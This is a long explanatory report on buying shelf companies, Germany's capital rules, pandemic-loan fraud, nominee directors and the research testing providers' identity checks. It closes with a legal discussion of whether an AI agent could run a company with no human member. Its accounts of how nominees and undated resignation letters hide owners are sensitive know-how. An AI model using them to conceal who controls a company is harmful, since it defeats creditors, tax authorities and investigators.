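| IamExpat | GmbH that has never traded | €28,000 to €30,000, including share capital and fees |
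| *Buy a Shelf Company in Germany (Vorratsgesellschaft)* | GmbH that has never traded | About €28,500 |
| FORIS | GmbH or UG | Part of a package at €369 a month |
| Uniwide | Offshore company | Same as a new one with nominee services |

An old company costs the seller little to keep. At today's fees, forming a Wyoming company and filing six annual reports costs about $460. A seller also has to pay for an agent and storage, but most of a price like $5,995 is probably for the company's early formation date.

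The 2019 GmbH is cheap for a different reason. A GmbH must have at least €25,000 of share capital, and no seller would hand over €25,000 in cash for $5,900. Either Clevver charges for the capital separately or the company no longer has it. If the company no longer has it, the buyer may have to replace it.

Most of the price of a GmbH that has never traded is the €25,000 already in the company. The company itself and the fees add about €3,000 to €5,000. FORIS says a company is ready for takeover within 24 hours, and the article on IamExpat gives a figure of five days. These times are for the handover, so they may not include the bank's checks or the registry's approval of a new name.

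### What comes with the company

The buyer gets an existing legal person with a registration number and registration date. An American shelf company typically has no EIN, bank account or contracts, according to a press release in Mammoth Times (2026). Clevver says some of its older companies come with a bank account. Uniwide sells only companies that have never had a bank account or done any business, which makes hidden debts less likely.

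A shelf company has no customers or reputation, and any accounts it has filed show no activity. In Britain anyone can read these accounts for free, along with the company's previous names and the dates its directors changed. A supplier who looked up Hannah's company would see that it had been inactive for years before she bought it.

Some sellers offer companies that have already traded. One seller on nexxt-change, a German exchange for buying and selling businesses, advertises a GmbH in Darmstadt that dates from 2018. It comes with annual accounts up to 2024 and a certificate from the tax office that it has no tax debts. The seller says the company's purpose is so broad that a buyer could save €500 to €800 in notary's fees by leaving it unchanged. The accounts are better evidence of a company's history than a registration date alone, but a company that has traded is also more likely to owe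 money.

The company keeps its debts when the shares change hands. If the seller had used Brackwell 112 to guarantee a loan and forgotten to mention it, the lender could still claim from the company after Hannah had bought and renamed it. Sellers therefore often promise in writing that the company has never traded. If the promise is false, Hannah can sue the seller, but the company still owes the lender. No register lists every contract or guarantee, so a search can't rule out hidden debts.

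Unpaid annual taxes are easier to find. A Delaware LLC that skipped its annual tax for 2023, 2024 and 2025 would owe $900 plus penalties and interest, and the state wouldn't certify its good standing until somebody paid.

The bank approved the account when the seller owned the company, so it will ask who Hannah is and what she plans to do with the company, and it may restrict the account until she answers. Buying a company with a bank account can therefore save less time than the seller's advertisement suggests.

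### Germany's second capital check

In Germany a shelf company is called a Vorratsgesellschaft, roughly "a company kept in reserve". A buyer who starts using one has to satisfy the registry again, much as if the company were new.

The reason is the share capital. *Potential Liability Upon (Re)Activation of Dormant Companies* (Demir and Wright, 2013), a briefing from the law firm GÖRG, explains that a GmbH's founders typically have to pay in at least half of the capital at formation and owe the company the rest. German law requires this capital so that the company starts with some money of its own, because its owners have limited liability. If a shelf company sits unused for years, that money may be gone by the time it has any creditors.

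#### The catering company

In June 2001 somebody registered a GmbH whose name included the word "twenty-fifth", presumably because it was one of a series. It had €25,000 of capital, and its only purpose was to manage its own assets. On 30 August the owner sold it to two buyers for €27,000 and promised that it had never traded. The same day, the buyers removed the director and appointed one of themselves. They also changed the company's name, seat and purpose, which now included a catering service.

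The new director applied to register the changes on 3 September but did not certify that the capital was still there. When the registry court asked for evidence, the company sent bank statements showing €24,987.32. The court rejected the application on 31 October because the certificate was still missing.

The company appealed. Earlier decisions by courts in Bavaria and Frankfurt favoured it, so the appeal court referred the question to the Federal Court of Justice (BGH), Germany's highest civil court. The BGH ruled against the company on 9 December 2002 (printed in MittBayNot, a journal for Bavarian notaries, 2003).

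Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) held that using a shelf company for the first time counts economically as a new formation. The director must therefore certify again that the shareholders have paid the required capital and that the company can freely use it. The registry can investigate further if it has reason to doubt the certificate.

The BGH thought a registry judge could usually tell an openly registered shelf company's first real use from the reorganization of an existing business, although critics of this approach had argued that this was difficult. Such a company's stated purpose is to manage its own assets, and the buyer normally has to register a new name, seat, purpose or director. The judge can take any of these changes as a sign that somebody is about to use the company.

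The court also said the bank statements weren't enough because they show what is in the account but not what the company owes elsewhere, and the new owners might already have started trading at a loss. The director takes responsibility for the company's whole financial position when she certifies the capital.

According to MittBayNot, the court accepted that saving time is a legitimate reason to buy a shelf company. It expected the certificate to cause no delay, because the money should still be there if the company has done nothing. This seems right for an honest buyer with a clean company. The catering company's owners spent 15 months on a dispute they could probably have avoided with one signed statement.

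#### Which companies count as empty shells

The BGH later applied the same rules to companies that had once traded and then stopped. In *GmbH* (2010), it clarified that the rules apply only to an "empty shell", meaning a company with no active business that the owners could continue, even in a changed form.

In that case, the founders registered a company in May 2003, and it opened a small language school in November. When it became insolvent, the insolvency administrator, who collects money for the creditors, argued that the November opening was a new formation. The BGH disagreed because the company had hired a lawyer within a week of registration and received consultants' invoices that autumn, and its stated purpose already included education. A founder who takes six months to prepare therefore doesn't need to certify the capital a second time.

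#### What a buyer can owe

If the owners start using an empty shell without telling the registry, they can owe the company the difference between its share capital and its actual worth. A 2012 BGH ruling limited this amount. Demir and Wright describe a company formed in 1993 with capital of 50,000 Deutschmarks (about €25,000). It had no assets left by 2003, and its owners restarted it in 2004 with a new name and business, without telling the registry. A new shareholder bought it for €7,500 in 2005, and it filed for insolvency in 2007. The administrator claimed the missing capital from the new shareholder.

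The BGH held that shareholders owe the gap as it stood when the company restarted, not the larger gap that may exist when it fails. But they have to prove how much money the company had at the restart, and this duty passes to anyone who later buys the shares.

If Tomas bought a GmbH with only €18,000 left of its €25,000 share capital and started trading without notifying the registry, he would owe the missing €7,000. He would owe the same amount even if the company later failed with €90,000 more debts than assets. If the court had measured the gap at insolvency instead of on the day he started trading, he would have owed €115,000. However, he would need records from that day to prove the size of the gap, and without them he might owe more.

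A buyer can also be held liable after notifying the registry. In a 2012 case in Düsseldorf, the buyer of a shelf GmbH paid for the shares with the company's own capital, and the director falsely certified that the company still had the money. The company had told the registry that it was "activating a shelf company", but the court considered this insufficient, and the shareholder had to pay €25,000.

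Insolvency administrators often uncover these cases. They look for companies that changed their name and business after a quiet period, then ask the shareholders to show that the capital was there. Demir and Wright call such claims a standard tool for administrators and advise anyone buying a German company to check whether it was ever an empty shell and, if so, whether its owners notified the registry.

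FORIS's *GmbH shelf company* advertises companies "without any liability risk", a claim that looks too broad given these rulings. It may be fair for debts from before the sale, because FORIS says it bears the founding risk, but the buyer still has to have the capital in place and certify it.

According to *Share capital*, a guide by the seller DNotV, the notary can hand the buyer a cheque for the capital straight after the sale. The buyer deposits it in a new account at a bank of their choice, which then runs its usual checks on the owners. DNotV recommends a bank that already knows the buyer, because a new bank would take much longer.

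### What an old date is worth

An old registration date is most valuable when a law gives special treatment to things that existed before a certain date. In France in the 1820s, a new newspaper needed royal permission, but one founded before 1822 could keep printing. Opponents of the government bought the rights to old newspapers that had closed and revived them.

Under modern rules, a company more often has to show what it has done. For larger public contracts, EU law lets a public body ask bidders for their turnover over the past three years and examples of similar work. If Tomas bought a shelf GmbH formed in 2019 and bid to run kayak courses for a German city, he would have to report no turnover and no courses. The city could reject a company formed last month for the same reason. The 8(a) programme, which helps disadvantaged small businesses win US federal contracts, has normally required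 two years in business, shown by tax returns that include revenue.

Lenders do something similar. American online lenders commonly ask for six months to two years in business, and banks often want at least two years. An old registration date can get an application past the first question on a form, but the lender usually then asks for evidence of trading, which a shelf company doesn't have. The date helps most with a lender or customer who doesn't check further. A buyer who lets a lender believe the company was trading all that time may be committing fraud.

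#### Pandemic loans

An old formation date was unusually valuable in the United States in 2020 because two federal loan programs excluded newer businesses. Under the Paycheck Protection Program (PPP), a business that was operating on 15 February 2020 could borrow about two and a half months of its payroll costs, up to $10 million, and the government would forgive the loan if the business spent it mainly on wages. The Small Business Administration (SBA), the federal agency for small firms, also offered disaster loans, with a cut-off date of 31 January 2020.

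A company formed in April 2020 missed both dates. A shelf company that was dormant in February 2020 was also ineligible, even if it had been registered in 2018 and so seemed to meet them. The law required the business to have been operating, and PPP borrowers also needed to have been paying staff or contractors that month.

The checks were weak at first because lenders could rely largely on what borrowers certified. In October 2020 the SBA's inspector general reported about $1.1 billion in disaster loans and grants to potentially ineligible businesses, including some whose EINs dated from after the cut-off. Comparing EIN dates with the cut-off would also catch a shelf company that had no EIN until somebody bought it.

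Prosecutors have concentrated on false records. Bloomberg Law's *Chicago Tax Preparer Sentenced for $3.6 Million Covid Loan Fraud* (2025) reports that Farooq Khan, who owned a tax preparation business, prepared or arranged at least 30 fraudulent applications for companies that weren't operating, and falsified their staff numbers and tax records. The applications brought in about $3.6 million, and a court sentenced him to 42 months in prison. He would have needed the false records regardless of how old the companies were or whether they had been founded or bought.

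The Fraud Section of the US Justice Department has prosecuted more than 200 people in over 130 criminal cases of PPP fraud, and has seized more than $78 million in cash. These totals are good evidence that inactive companies were useful for fraud, but they don't separate bought companies from those the defendants founded or already owned, so we can learn little from them about the trade in shelf companies.

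Payroll claims are easier to check afterwards than a company's history. Employers report wages to the IRS, so an investigator can compare the payroll on a loan application with the company's tax filings. A fraudster who buys an old company has no payroll filings from before the cut-off, and forged ones won't match the government's records.

### Buying compared with registering

In this table, the price of a new Wyoming company comes from Wyoming Agents' *Cheapest Way to Form a Wyoming Corporation*, and the price of a new Delaware company comes from Delaware Registered Agent's *Delaware Incorporation*. Both prices include the first year of the agent's service. The Delaware price also includes the state's $50 surcharge for 24-hour service.

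| Place | New company | Shelf company |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Four to eight weeks; at least €12,500 paid in, plus fees | Handover in one to five days, according to sellers; €28,000 to €30,000 |
| Wyoming | Immediate online; $150 | Handover after a private sale; $645 to $5,995 in 2011, depending on age |
| Delaware | Next business day; $204 | Handover after a private sale; price depends on age |
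| British Virgin Islands | One or two working days after the agent's checks | Uniwide charges the same as for a new company with nominee services |

Germany is the only one of these places where buying clearly saves time. If Tomas signs at a notary's office on Monday and deposits the cheque on Tuesday, his bank might approve the account in a day or take four weeks. But a new GmbH needs somewhere to receive its capital before the registry will accept the company, so the average of four to eight weeks to form one probably includes some of the bank's checks too. Buying might therefore save him about a month. He would still have to wait for the registry to approve the new name, and for a tax number if the company doesn't have one.

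He pays the seller a margin of a few thousand euros for that month, and he needs more than twice as much cash at the start. The extra €12,500 stays in his company, and he can spend it on boats. He also takes the risk that the seller is wrong about the company's past. He would avoid that risk by registering a new GmbH, which has no past.

In Wyoming, a founder, or an AI system acting for one, can register a new company online faster than they could buy a shelf company. The new company also costs less and has no debts from an earlier owner. A buyer of a shelf company pays extra only for its earlier formation date, and most lenders and government purchasers will ask what the company has done since then.

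## Nominee directors and the checks on who is behind a company

Ruth and Milo want to set up a Singapore company to sell their kayak bags there, but at least one of its directors has to live in Singapore, and neither of them does. For a yearly fee, Mei Lin, an employee of a local corporate service provider, joins Milo on the board of Saltmarsh Singapore. She signs the annual filings and leaves the decisions to him.

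Mei Lin is a nominee director, and Milo, who instructs her, is her nominator. A nominee shareholder holds shares in her own name, votes as the real owner asks and passes on the dividends. If Mei Lin held Ruth's shares this way, the list of shareholders would show Mei Lin, but Ruth would still be the beneficial owner.

### Lawful reasons to use one

Most nominee arrangements are probably lawful and harmless, according to *Signatures for Sale* (Nielson and Sharman, 2022), a report for the World Bank and the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime. Residence rules like Singapore's force many foreign owners to hire a nominee. Nielson and Sharman also had to find local directors when they formed companies in Australia and New Zealand for their research.

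A large business group may have dozens of holding companies that each own one building or patent. Their boards have almost nothing to decide, so one person can reasonably sit on all of them. An investor may also put a nominee on a company's board to watch over its money, and that nominee may work harder than the other directors. Stockbrokers hold customers' shares in their own names because trades settle more easily that way.

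Other owners want privacy. A nominee could keep Ruth's name off a public list where a business rival might look for it, but a creditor or tax inspector checking the same list would not find her there either.

### Three private papers

The register shows Mei Lin as a director who can act for the company, so Milo would want some protection against her doing so without his consent. *How the nominee trick works*, by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), describes three documents that nominees in British Virgin Islands companies have commonly signed. In the first, the nominee promises to act only on the beneficial owner's instructions. The second is a general power of attorney, which lets the owner open accounts, sign contracts and collect debts for the company. The third is a letter of resignation that the nominee signs but doesn't date.

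*Signatures for Sale* describes how one of its two authors formed an English company with a nominee director and received a power of attorney and an undated resignation. He and the nominee also promised not to take legal action against each other.

The registry doesn't receive any of these papers, so a landlord who looked up such a company would find a director who appears able to sign a lease, but nothing about the person who decides whether to pay the rent.

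The papers only partly protect the owner. A nominee is still legally a director and can make binding decisions, which the owner might need a long court case to undo. After Ferdinand Marcos, the former dictator of the Philippines, died, the nominees who held his embezzled money in Switzerland apparently took control of much of it, against his family's wishes. Nielson and Sharman conclude that an owner who wants more secrecy has to accept less control.

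### Fees and waiting times

Most of the known fees come from scandals, so they are a better guide to the cheap end of the trade than to what it costs to hire someone like Mei Lin. The last figure in this table comes from *Seychelles secrets*, a joint investigation by Finance Uncovered, the BBC and the Seychelles broadcaster. Nielson and Sharman collected the others.

| Nominee | Companies | Payment |
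|---|---|---|
| Employee of Mossack Fonseca, Panama | Tens of thousands | Salary of $6,000 a year; clients paid the firm $150 a year for a nominee director |
| Part-time worker, New Zealand, 2009 | Several, including one in an arms case | $15 per signature |
| Canadian resident | 200 | $100 per directorship |
| IT worker, Seychelles | More than 180 UK firms over six years | $250 a month |

At Mossack Fonseca, the fees from 40 clients would have covered the nominee's salary. Prices this low make sense only if the nominee does nothing but sign, because a director who read the accounts and took advice before signing a contract would have to charge far more.

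Hiring a nominee adds little time, because the provider already has people to appoint. One provider's order form had tick boxes for nominee shareholders and for a director from its own staff. Another, which sold Seychelles companies, told the researchers that it usually formed one within 24 hours of receiving the form, the customer's identity documents and the payment. It expected a bank account to take a further 7 to 10 working days. The provider's own checks and the bank's are therefore still the slow steps for a customer who uses a nominee.

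### A nominee's legal duties

Mei Lin has the same legal duties as any other director. In New Zealand, for example, a nominee must act in good faith and in what she believes to be the company's best interests, and Hong Kong law also treats nominees as directors. Even if she promises Milo in writing to follow his orders, she keeps those duties. If he told her to sign false accounts, she would be responsible for signing them.

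The person giving the orders can be liable too. Under British law, someone whose instructions a company's directors are accustomed to follow is a shadow director. Ruth owns 40 percent of Hannah's company in Whitstable and has no seat on its board. If Hannah habitually did whatever Ruth told her, a court could treat Ruth as a shadow director, even if Ruth had never heard the term. American law is looser. When international assessors examined the United States in 2016, they found that no state expressly allowed or banned nominee directors, and that nominees needed no licence and didn't have to disclose whom they acted for.

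Enforcement has been much weaker than the law. In 2012 the campaign group Global Witness reported that nominee directors of British companies could certify a company as dormant while tens of millions of pounds passed through its accounts, with little risk of punishment. A nominee in Panama, whose British company was linked to a corruption scandal in Kyrgyzstan, told the group that he had acted as "nominee director ONLY" and had no access to the company's daily operations. That isn't a defence in British law, but the British authorities would have had to reach him in Panama to enforce it.

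### From Sark to the Seychelles

Sark is a small island in the English Channel with its own laws. English law taxes a company partly according to where its directors manage it, so in the 1990s owners elsewhere paid Sark residents to serve as directors and claimed their companies were run from the island.

The best-known of these directors was Philip Croshaw. According to The Independent, the local financial commission believed he was or had been a director of 3,000 to 4,000 companies. A 2,000-hour working year divided among that many companies would give each one 30 to 40 minutes.

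In 1999 the British government won a court order disqualifying Croshaw as a director. The judge said the court wouldn't tolerate someone taking on so many companies and then giving up all responsibility for them. The trade minister's department announced "a fatal blow" to nominee directorships. But the ruling applied only to Croshaw, and ICIJ's *‘Fatal Blow’ Against Sham Corporate Directors Not So Fatal After All* describes how others from Sark moved to Cyprus, Dubai, Mauritius, Vanuatu and Nevis and carried on.

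*Secrecy for Sale* (Center for Public Integrity, 2012), a joint investigation by ICIJ, the Guardian and the BBC, covers 28 nominee directors who fronted more than 21,500 companies, an average of almost 770 each. One of them, Sarah Petre-Mears, appeared in official records as controlling more than 1,200, and her business partner Edward Petre-Mears was a director of at least 1,100 more, according to KUNC's *The 38-Year-Old Woman Who Controls More Than 1,200 Companies* (2012), which quotes the Guardian. The practice wasn't illegal in itself, and the nominees generally said they were protecting their clients' legitimate privacy. One said through his lawyer that he was a genuine director who could refuse to sign.

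Britain then made companies name their beneficial owners on a public register, and some formation agents switched to English limited partnerships, which were exempt. Finance Uncovered counted 927 British firms that 32 nominees linked to one Seychelles agency had set up for hidden owners. Of these, 832 were limited partnerships formed since 2017, about a fifth of all the limited partnerships registered in England, Wales and Northern Ireland in that time. One nominee, Luther Denis, the IT worker in the table, had never been to Britain. The reporters didn't suggest that he or the agency had broken the law.

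A minister rejected a proposal in Parliament to extend the ownership rules to these partnerships, arguing that they have no legal personality, so nobody can own them and they can't hold property. Elspeth Berry, a specialist in partnership law, called this nonsense, since somebody always controls a business. She seems to be right in practice, because one of the partnerships that Denis fronted had registered as the owner of an oil tanker, which ran aground near Odesa in 2019.

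The public register also failed in a case where it did apply. Savaro Limited, a British company, had ordered the ammonium nitrate that exploded in Beirut's port in August 2020 and killed more than 200 people. The register listed a woman in Cyprus, Marina Psyllou, as the company's owner. In January 2021 she told journalists that she was acting for someone else. The identity check that Britain has since introduced would have confirmed that Psyllou was a real person, but not that she owned the company.

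### New Zealand made nominees harder to find

In December 2009, authorities in Bangkok searched a cargo plane flying from North Korea to Iran and found explosives and rocket-propelled grenades. A New Zealand company had leased the plane. The company's only director was Lu Zhang, a recent immigrant who was earning $15 a signature from a local company provider and knew nothing about the weapons. A court convicted her of 74 counts of making false statements on company forms but imposed no penalty. Nobody at the provider faced charges for hiding the people behind the shipment.

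New Zealand changed its law in 2014. Every company now needs a director who is a real person living there or, in limited cases, in Australia, and who gives the registry a date of birth. The government also set up a team of 17 people to check service providers and look into suspicious companies.

When Nielson and Sharman formed a company in New Zealand in 2018, local providers refused to act as nominee directors because the new rules made them liable. Nielson and Sharman think criminals' use of New Zealand companies fell significantly under these rules, although this is a judgement, not a count. The rules affected less than 1 percent of the country's 550,000 companies, so most honest owners would hardly have noticed.

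Singapore and New Zealand both require a resident director. Singapore has a large trade in nominees, but New Zealand had almost none on offer, at least in 2018. This is probably because nominees stand to lose more in New Zealand, and few people will take the job for $15 a signature if they face a real risk of prosecution.

### Thousands of emails asking for a company

These cases show how nominees and their agents behaved when journalists or police tracked them down, but not how often an ordinary provider would sell a company to a stranger without asking who he was. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, has set the rules against money laundering since 1989. By 2011 nearly every country had accepted its standard that the authorities must be able to trace a company to the human behind it. For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman asked providers for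 companies to test whether they followed this standard.

The researchers searched the internet for firms that form companies and found 3,773, of which 1,785 were in the United States. They invented 21 consultants from different countries and sent emails in their names between March 2011 and July 2012. Each consultant claimed to want a company to limit his liability, reduce his taxes and keep his affairs confidential. He asked what it would cost and which identity documents he would have to send. Most firms received two emails, from different consultants and at least three months apart, so that the firms wouldn't notice the test.

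The researchers randomly assigned each firm a version of the email. Some consultants came from low-risk countries, while others came from places with a reputation for corruption or terrorist financing, or gave hints that should have worried a careful firm. A firm that followed the rules would have asked the risky customers for more proof.

The researchers counted a reply as fully compliant if the firm wanted a certified copy of a photo identity document, and partly compliant if an ordinary copy was enough. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) gives the totals for 7,146 emails. The last column is calculated from those totals.

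| Response | Emails | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for photo identification | 1,418 | 51% |
| Refused the business | 747 | 27% |
| Offered a company without identification | 616 | 22% |
| No reply | 4,365 | |

About half the firms that asked for identification wanted a certified copy, so only a quarter of all replies met the standard in full.

The totals could mislead in either direction. The researchers never bought a company in this experiment, so a firm that offered one without asking for a passport might still have asked for it before taking payment. Many of the firms that didn't reply may have ignored foreign customers, so their silence is weak evidence of how careful they are.

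#### Tax havens did better than rich countries

The researchers also calculated how many firms a customer would have to approach, on average, before one offered a company without requiring identification. The average was more than 25 in offshore centres, 12 in developing countries and about 10 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Britain, Australia, Canada and the United States all did poorly.

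American firms received 2,996 of the emails and didn't answer 2,336 of them. Of the rest, 324 firms refused, 62 asked for photo identification and 274 did not. This means more than four in five of the firms willing to sell a company didn't ask for photo identification. Firms in Delaware, Wyoming and Nevada were especially lax.

The law probably explains much of this difference, because agents in the British Virgin Islands have to check their customers and registered agents in Delaware and Wyoming don't. Most of the American firms were ignoring an international standard that the US government had promoted but hadn't written into law.

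Findley and colleagues compared the results with a database of each country's laws. Places with stricter laws on paper in 2010 tended to have more careful firms, and the authors call the relationship "relatively strong". But the laws accounted for only about 17 percent of the variation between countries, so most of the variation must have other causes, such as how well regulators enforce the rules or what kinds of customers the firms usually serve.

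The good results offshore also need some caution, because the experiment tested only whether agents would ask a stranger for a passport by email. Agents who do that can still keep poor records on the clients they already have. In 2015 Mossack Fonseca didn't know who owned most of its Seychelles companies.

#### Risky customers were treated much like safe ones

The hints in the emails made little difference overall. According to BYU News, published by Nielson's university at the time, firms became less willing to sell an anonymous company only when the email suggested a link to terrorist financing or mentioned the IRS. Firms became more willing to bend the rules, on average, when the email hinted at corruption.

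Few firms in the experiment seemed to be judging the customer at all. This may be the most damaging result, because the FATF tells firms to match their checks to the risk. A firm that asks everybody for a passport will at least catch careless criminals, which a firm that asks nobody won't do.

### The same test ten years later

The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 emails. They also ran a related study, Banking Bad, which asked for corporate bank accounts and so isn't directly comparable with the first round.

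| Response, as a share of emails | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refused | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Asked for a certified copy | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Asked for an ordinary copy | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Asked for no identification | 8.7% | 10.0% |

A customer would now have had to approach about 10 firms to find one that asked for no identification, compared with 11 before. That difference is too small to mean much, and the two lists of firms differed because the researchers had searched harder the second time, some firms had closed, including Mossack Fonseca, and new ones had opened. Still, it is hard to find any improvement in these figures after a decade of governments tightening their rules.

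Nielson and Sharman used the replies from both recent studies to find out how often firms offered nominees to customers who hadn't asked for one. They report that 14 percent of the 3,373 firms willing to do business did so, but 75 of the 473 offers they counted came from firms that refused the customer. Without those, the figure is about 12 percent.

Many of the remaining offers may only have been ways to satisfy a residence rule. The researchers counted any mention of a local or resident director, and firms mentioned nominees most often in Singapore (43 of 60 replies) and Australia (20 of 28), which both require a resident director. The figure is therefore a poor measure of how many firms were selling secrecy. Some certainly were, including a few that offered to present a stand-in to a bank as the owner.

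Of the 473 offers, 287 came from firms that also asked for photo identification. Customers of these firms could keep their names off the public register, but police with the legal power to demand the firms' records could still get the names. This suggests that a nominee matters much less when the provider is honest.

Firms in countries with a beneficial ownership register were more likely to mention nominees, receiving 42 percent of the emails and making 56 percent of the offers. Owners may want a nominee more when a register would otherwise show their names, or countries with large financial industries may tend to have both registers and nominees. The emails don't show which explanation is right.

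### The 2022 ownership standard

The FATF revised its standard on company ownership, Recommendation 24, in March 2022, after both rounds of emails. Countries had previously been free to deal with nominees through almost any mechanism they liked. They now have to choose one of three approaches:

- make nominees disclose their status and their nominator's identity, and make the status public
- license professional nominees, and have both facts reported to the authority that collects ownership information
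- ban nominees

The revised standard also defines a nominee for the first time and states that a nominee is never the beneficial owner. If a company has a nominee, the authorities have to identify the human for whom the nominee ultimately acts. Even if Mei Lin's name were the only one on Saltmarsh Singapore's public documents, the government's ownership record would still have to lead to Ruth and Milo.

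Countries must now also assess the risks of foreign companies that have a sufficient link to them, such as owning a lot of property there or using a local service provider. Savaro was registered in Britain, its nominee was in Cyprus, and its real owner could have been anywhere, so no single country had both a reason to investigate and the power to do it. The revision makes it harder for a government to ignore such a company, but it doesn't give British officials any authority in Cyprus.

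The FATF can't fine anyone, so it relies on assessing countries and publishing the results. A bad assessment can make foreign banks wary of a country's customers. According to Modern Diplomacy's *Global Financial Watchdog Targets Shell Firms as Money Laundering “Getaway Cars”* (2025), the FATF's president said that the next round of assessments would focus on whether company registers work in practice. The round lasts six years, so some countries won't be assessed on this until around the end of the decade or later.

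Switzerland had rolled back some of its transparency requirements by September 2025, and the United States had exempted domestic companies from the Corporate Transparency Act. The exemption covers more than 99 percent of the businesses that previously had to report, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

### Singapore's licensed nominees

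Singapore chose something close to the second approach. According to *Corporate Service Providers Act 2024*, a guide by ACRA, the country's company registry, the new law took effect on 9 June 2025. A person may work as a nominee director as a business only if a registered service provider has arranged the appointment and judged that person fit and proper for it. Every firm that provides company services in or from Singapore must register, including firms that escaped the earlier rules because they never file papers with the registry.

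A companion law took effect a week later. It requires companies to tell ACRA which directors and shareholders are nominees and who their nominators are, as Allen & Gledhill's *Companies and Limited Liability Partnerships (Miscellaneous Amendments) Act 2024* explains. For Saltmarsh Singapore, ACRA would have Milo's name as well as Mei Lin's.

A nominee who breaks the rule faces a fine of up to S$10,000, according to Sovereign Group's *Singapore approves changes to regime for CSPs and nominee directors and shareholders*. Service providers risk up to S$100,000 for each breach, according to Yuen Law's *Corporate Service Providers Act*. The minister who presented the bill said some firms had appointed people clearly unfit to be directors.

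The law should barely slow Ruth and Milo down, because the provider can assess Mei Lin before they contact it. They may wait longer if fewer people are willing to serve or if providers look more closely at foreign customers. The law's main weakness is that it leaves the judgement to the firm that earns the fee. Fines of S$100,000 give a careful firm a reason to turn people down only if ACRA inspects the firms that don't.

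### Companies for North Korean IT workers

Andres Knobel, a researcher at the campaign group Tax Justice Network, has considered whether an AI agent could hire a nominee remotely. He points out in ACAMS Today's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025) that at least one human would then be involved, even if only on paper. In a recent criminal case, remote actors got a great deal of help from local people, although there were humans on both sides.

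From about 2021 to October 2024, North Korean IT workers used the stolen identities of more than 80 Americans to get remote jobs at more than 100 US companies, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. The workers needed people in the United States to keep the laptops employers sent and to receive the pay.

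Kejia Wang, of New Jersey, managed the American side and supervised at least five helpers, who kept hundreds of laptops in their homes. He and one of those helpers, Zhenxing Wang, created shell companies, including Hopana Tech LLC, Tony WKJ LLC and Independent Lab LLC, and opened financial accounts for them. The companies had no staff or business, but they made the workers look as if they belonged to genuine American firms. They also received millions of dollars from the employers, much of which then went abroad.

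The prosecutors didn't describe the two men as nominees, but the men did what nominees do, giving hidden controllers overseas a local person to act as the front. If they formed the companies in their own names, both would have passed an identity check like Britain's, because they were real people living in the country. A bank would have had a better chance of noticing a problem, since it could see what kind of money arrived and where it went.

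| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 2021 | The scheme begins |
| 2023 | Kejia Wang travels to China twice to meet people involved, including a former classmate he knows is North Korean |
| October 2024 | Federal agents search eight places in three states, recover more than 70 laptops and other devices, and seize the shell companies' websites |
| June 2025 | Prosecutors announce charges against ten people and the seizure of 29 financial accounts |
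| September 2025 and January 2026 | The two Wangs plead guilty |
| April 2026 | A court sentences Kejia Wang to 108 months in prison and Zhenxing Wang to 92 months |

The scheme ran for about three years before the searches, and the first guilty plea came more than four years after it began. It brought North Korea more than $5 million and cost the employers at least $3 million in legal fees, network repairs and other losses. One worker also gained access to a defence contractor's export-controlled files.

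The six American helpers received about $696,000, an average of $116,000 each, according to the Justice Department's *Nine Charged with Alleged Scheme to Generate Revenue for North Korean Government* (2025). The court ordered the two Wangs to forfeit $600,000, most of which the government had collected by April 2026. The 29 seized accounts held only tens of thousands of dollars, so nearly all of the $5 million had probably left the country by then. The other eight defendants, six Chinese and two Taiwanese nationals, were still at large when the court sentenced the Wangs. The State Department was offering up to $5 million for information about them and a suspected IT worker.

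## Whether an AI agent can found or run a company

Suppose Milo hands the daily running of Saltmarsh Kayaks to an AI agent, a program that can pursue a goal over many steps using online tools. The agent sets prices, answers customers and pays the landlord. Milo is still the only director, and Ruth still owns most of the shares. This arrangement is lawful, and in nearly every American state software can make a binding contract for a company even if no human reviews the terms. It is less clear whether the agent could run the company without Ruth and Milo.

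### Directors, managers and members

An AI agent can't be a director of a Delaware corporation, because state law requires directors to be natural persons (humans), as Arbel, Goldstein and Salib note in *How to Count AIs*. Milo could follow the agent's advice on everything, but he would still have a director's duties, as Mei Lin does in Singapore when she follows his instructions. British companies need at least one human director, and only humans can manage a private limited company in Germany or Estonia. The British Virgin Islands lets one company serve as director of another, but the licensed agent must still identify the human behind them.

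The rules for an LLC are looser, because it doesn't need a board. A Delaware LLC must have at least one member, and an authorized person has to sign its certificate. Delaware's definition of a person covers humans, companies, trusts and other entities. An AI agent is probably none of these, so it couldn't be a member or manager in its own name. But the members can put almost any rules into the operating agreement, the private contract that governs an LLC. They could agree that the company will do whatever a certain program decides, and the program would run the company without holding any office.

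### An LLC with no human member

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in a 2014 article, *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, that a human could set up a company controlled by a program and then leave it. For example, Milo could form Driftwood LLC as its only member, sign an operating agreement that commits it to follow a program's decisions, transfer ten kayaks and some cash to it, and resign without being replaced. If Driftwood survives without a member, the program controls a legal person that owns property and can sue, and no human can vote to overrule it.

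Driftwood may not survive without a member. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law that many states have adopted, an LLC must dissolve after 90 consecutive days without one. Bayern thinks the operating agreement can change this rule, because it isn't on the act's list of provisions that an agreement can't change. Delaware gives an LLC 90 days to find a new member unless its operating agreement sets a different period. It isn't clear how long a period a Delaware court would accept.

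Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, argued in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that Bayern's reading goes against the purpose of the LLC statutes and that courts would be unlikely to accept it. Bayern replied in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) that his critics were relying on a judge's unease about the result, and that this unease doesn't change what the statutes allow. Bayern seems to be right about the wording of the uniform act. But judges often consider a statute's purpose as well as its wording, and no court appears to have ruled on a company like Driftwood.

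*Legal Personhood*, a forum post, describes another route through Tennessee, which lets the members of an LLC govern it by voting through software. AI agents would vote to have one such LLC found a second, and a lawyer hired through the first would submit the papers to the state. The plan needs an existing LLC and a lawyer willing to act for it, so humans would still be involved at both stages.

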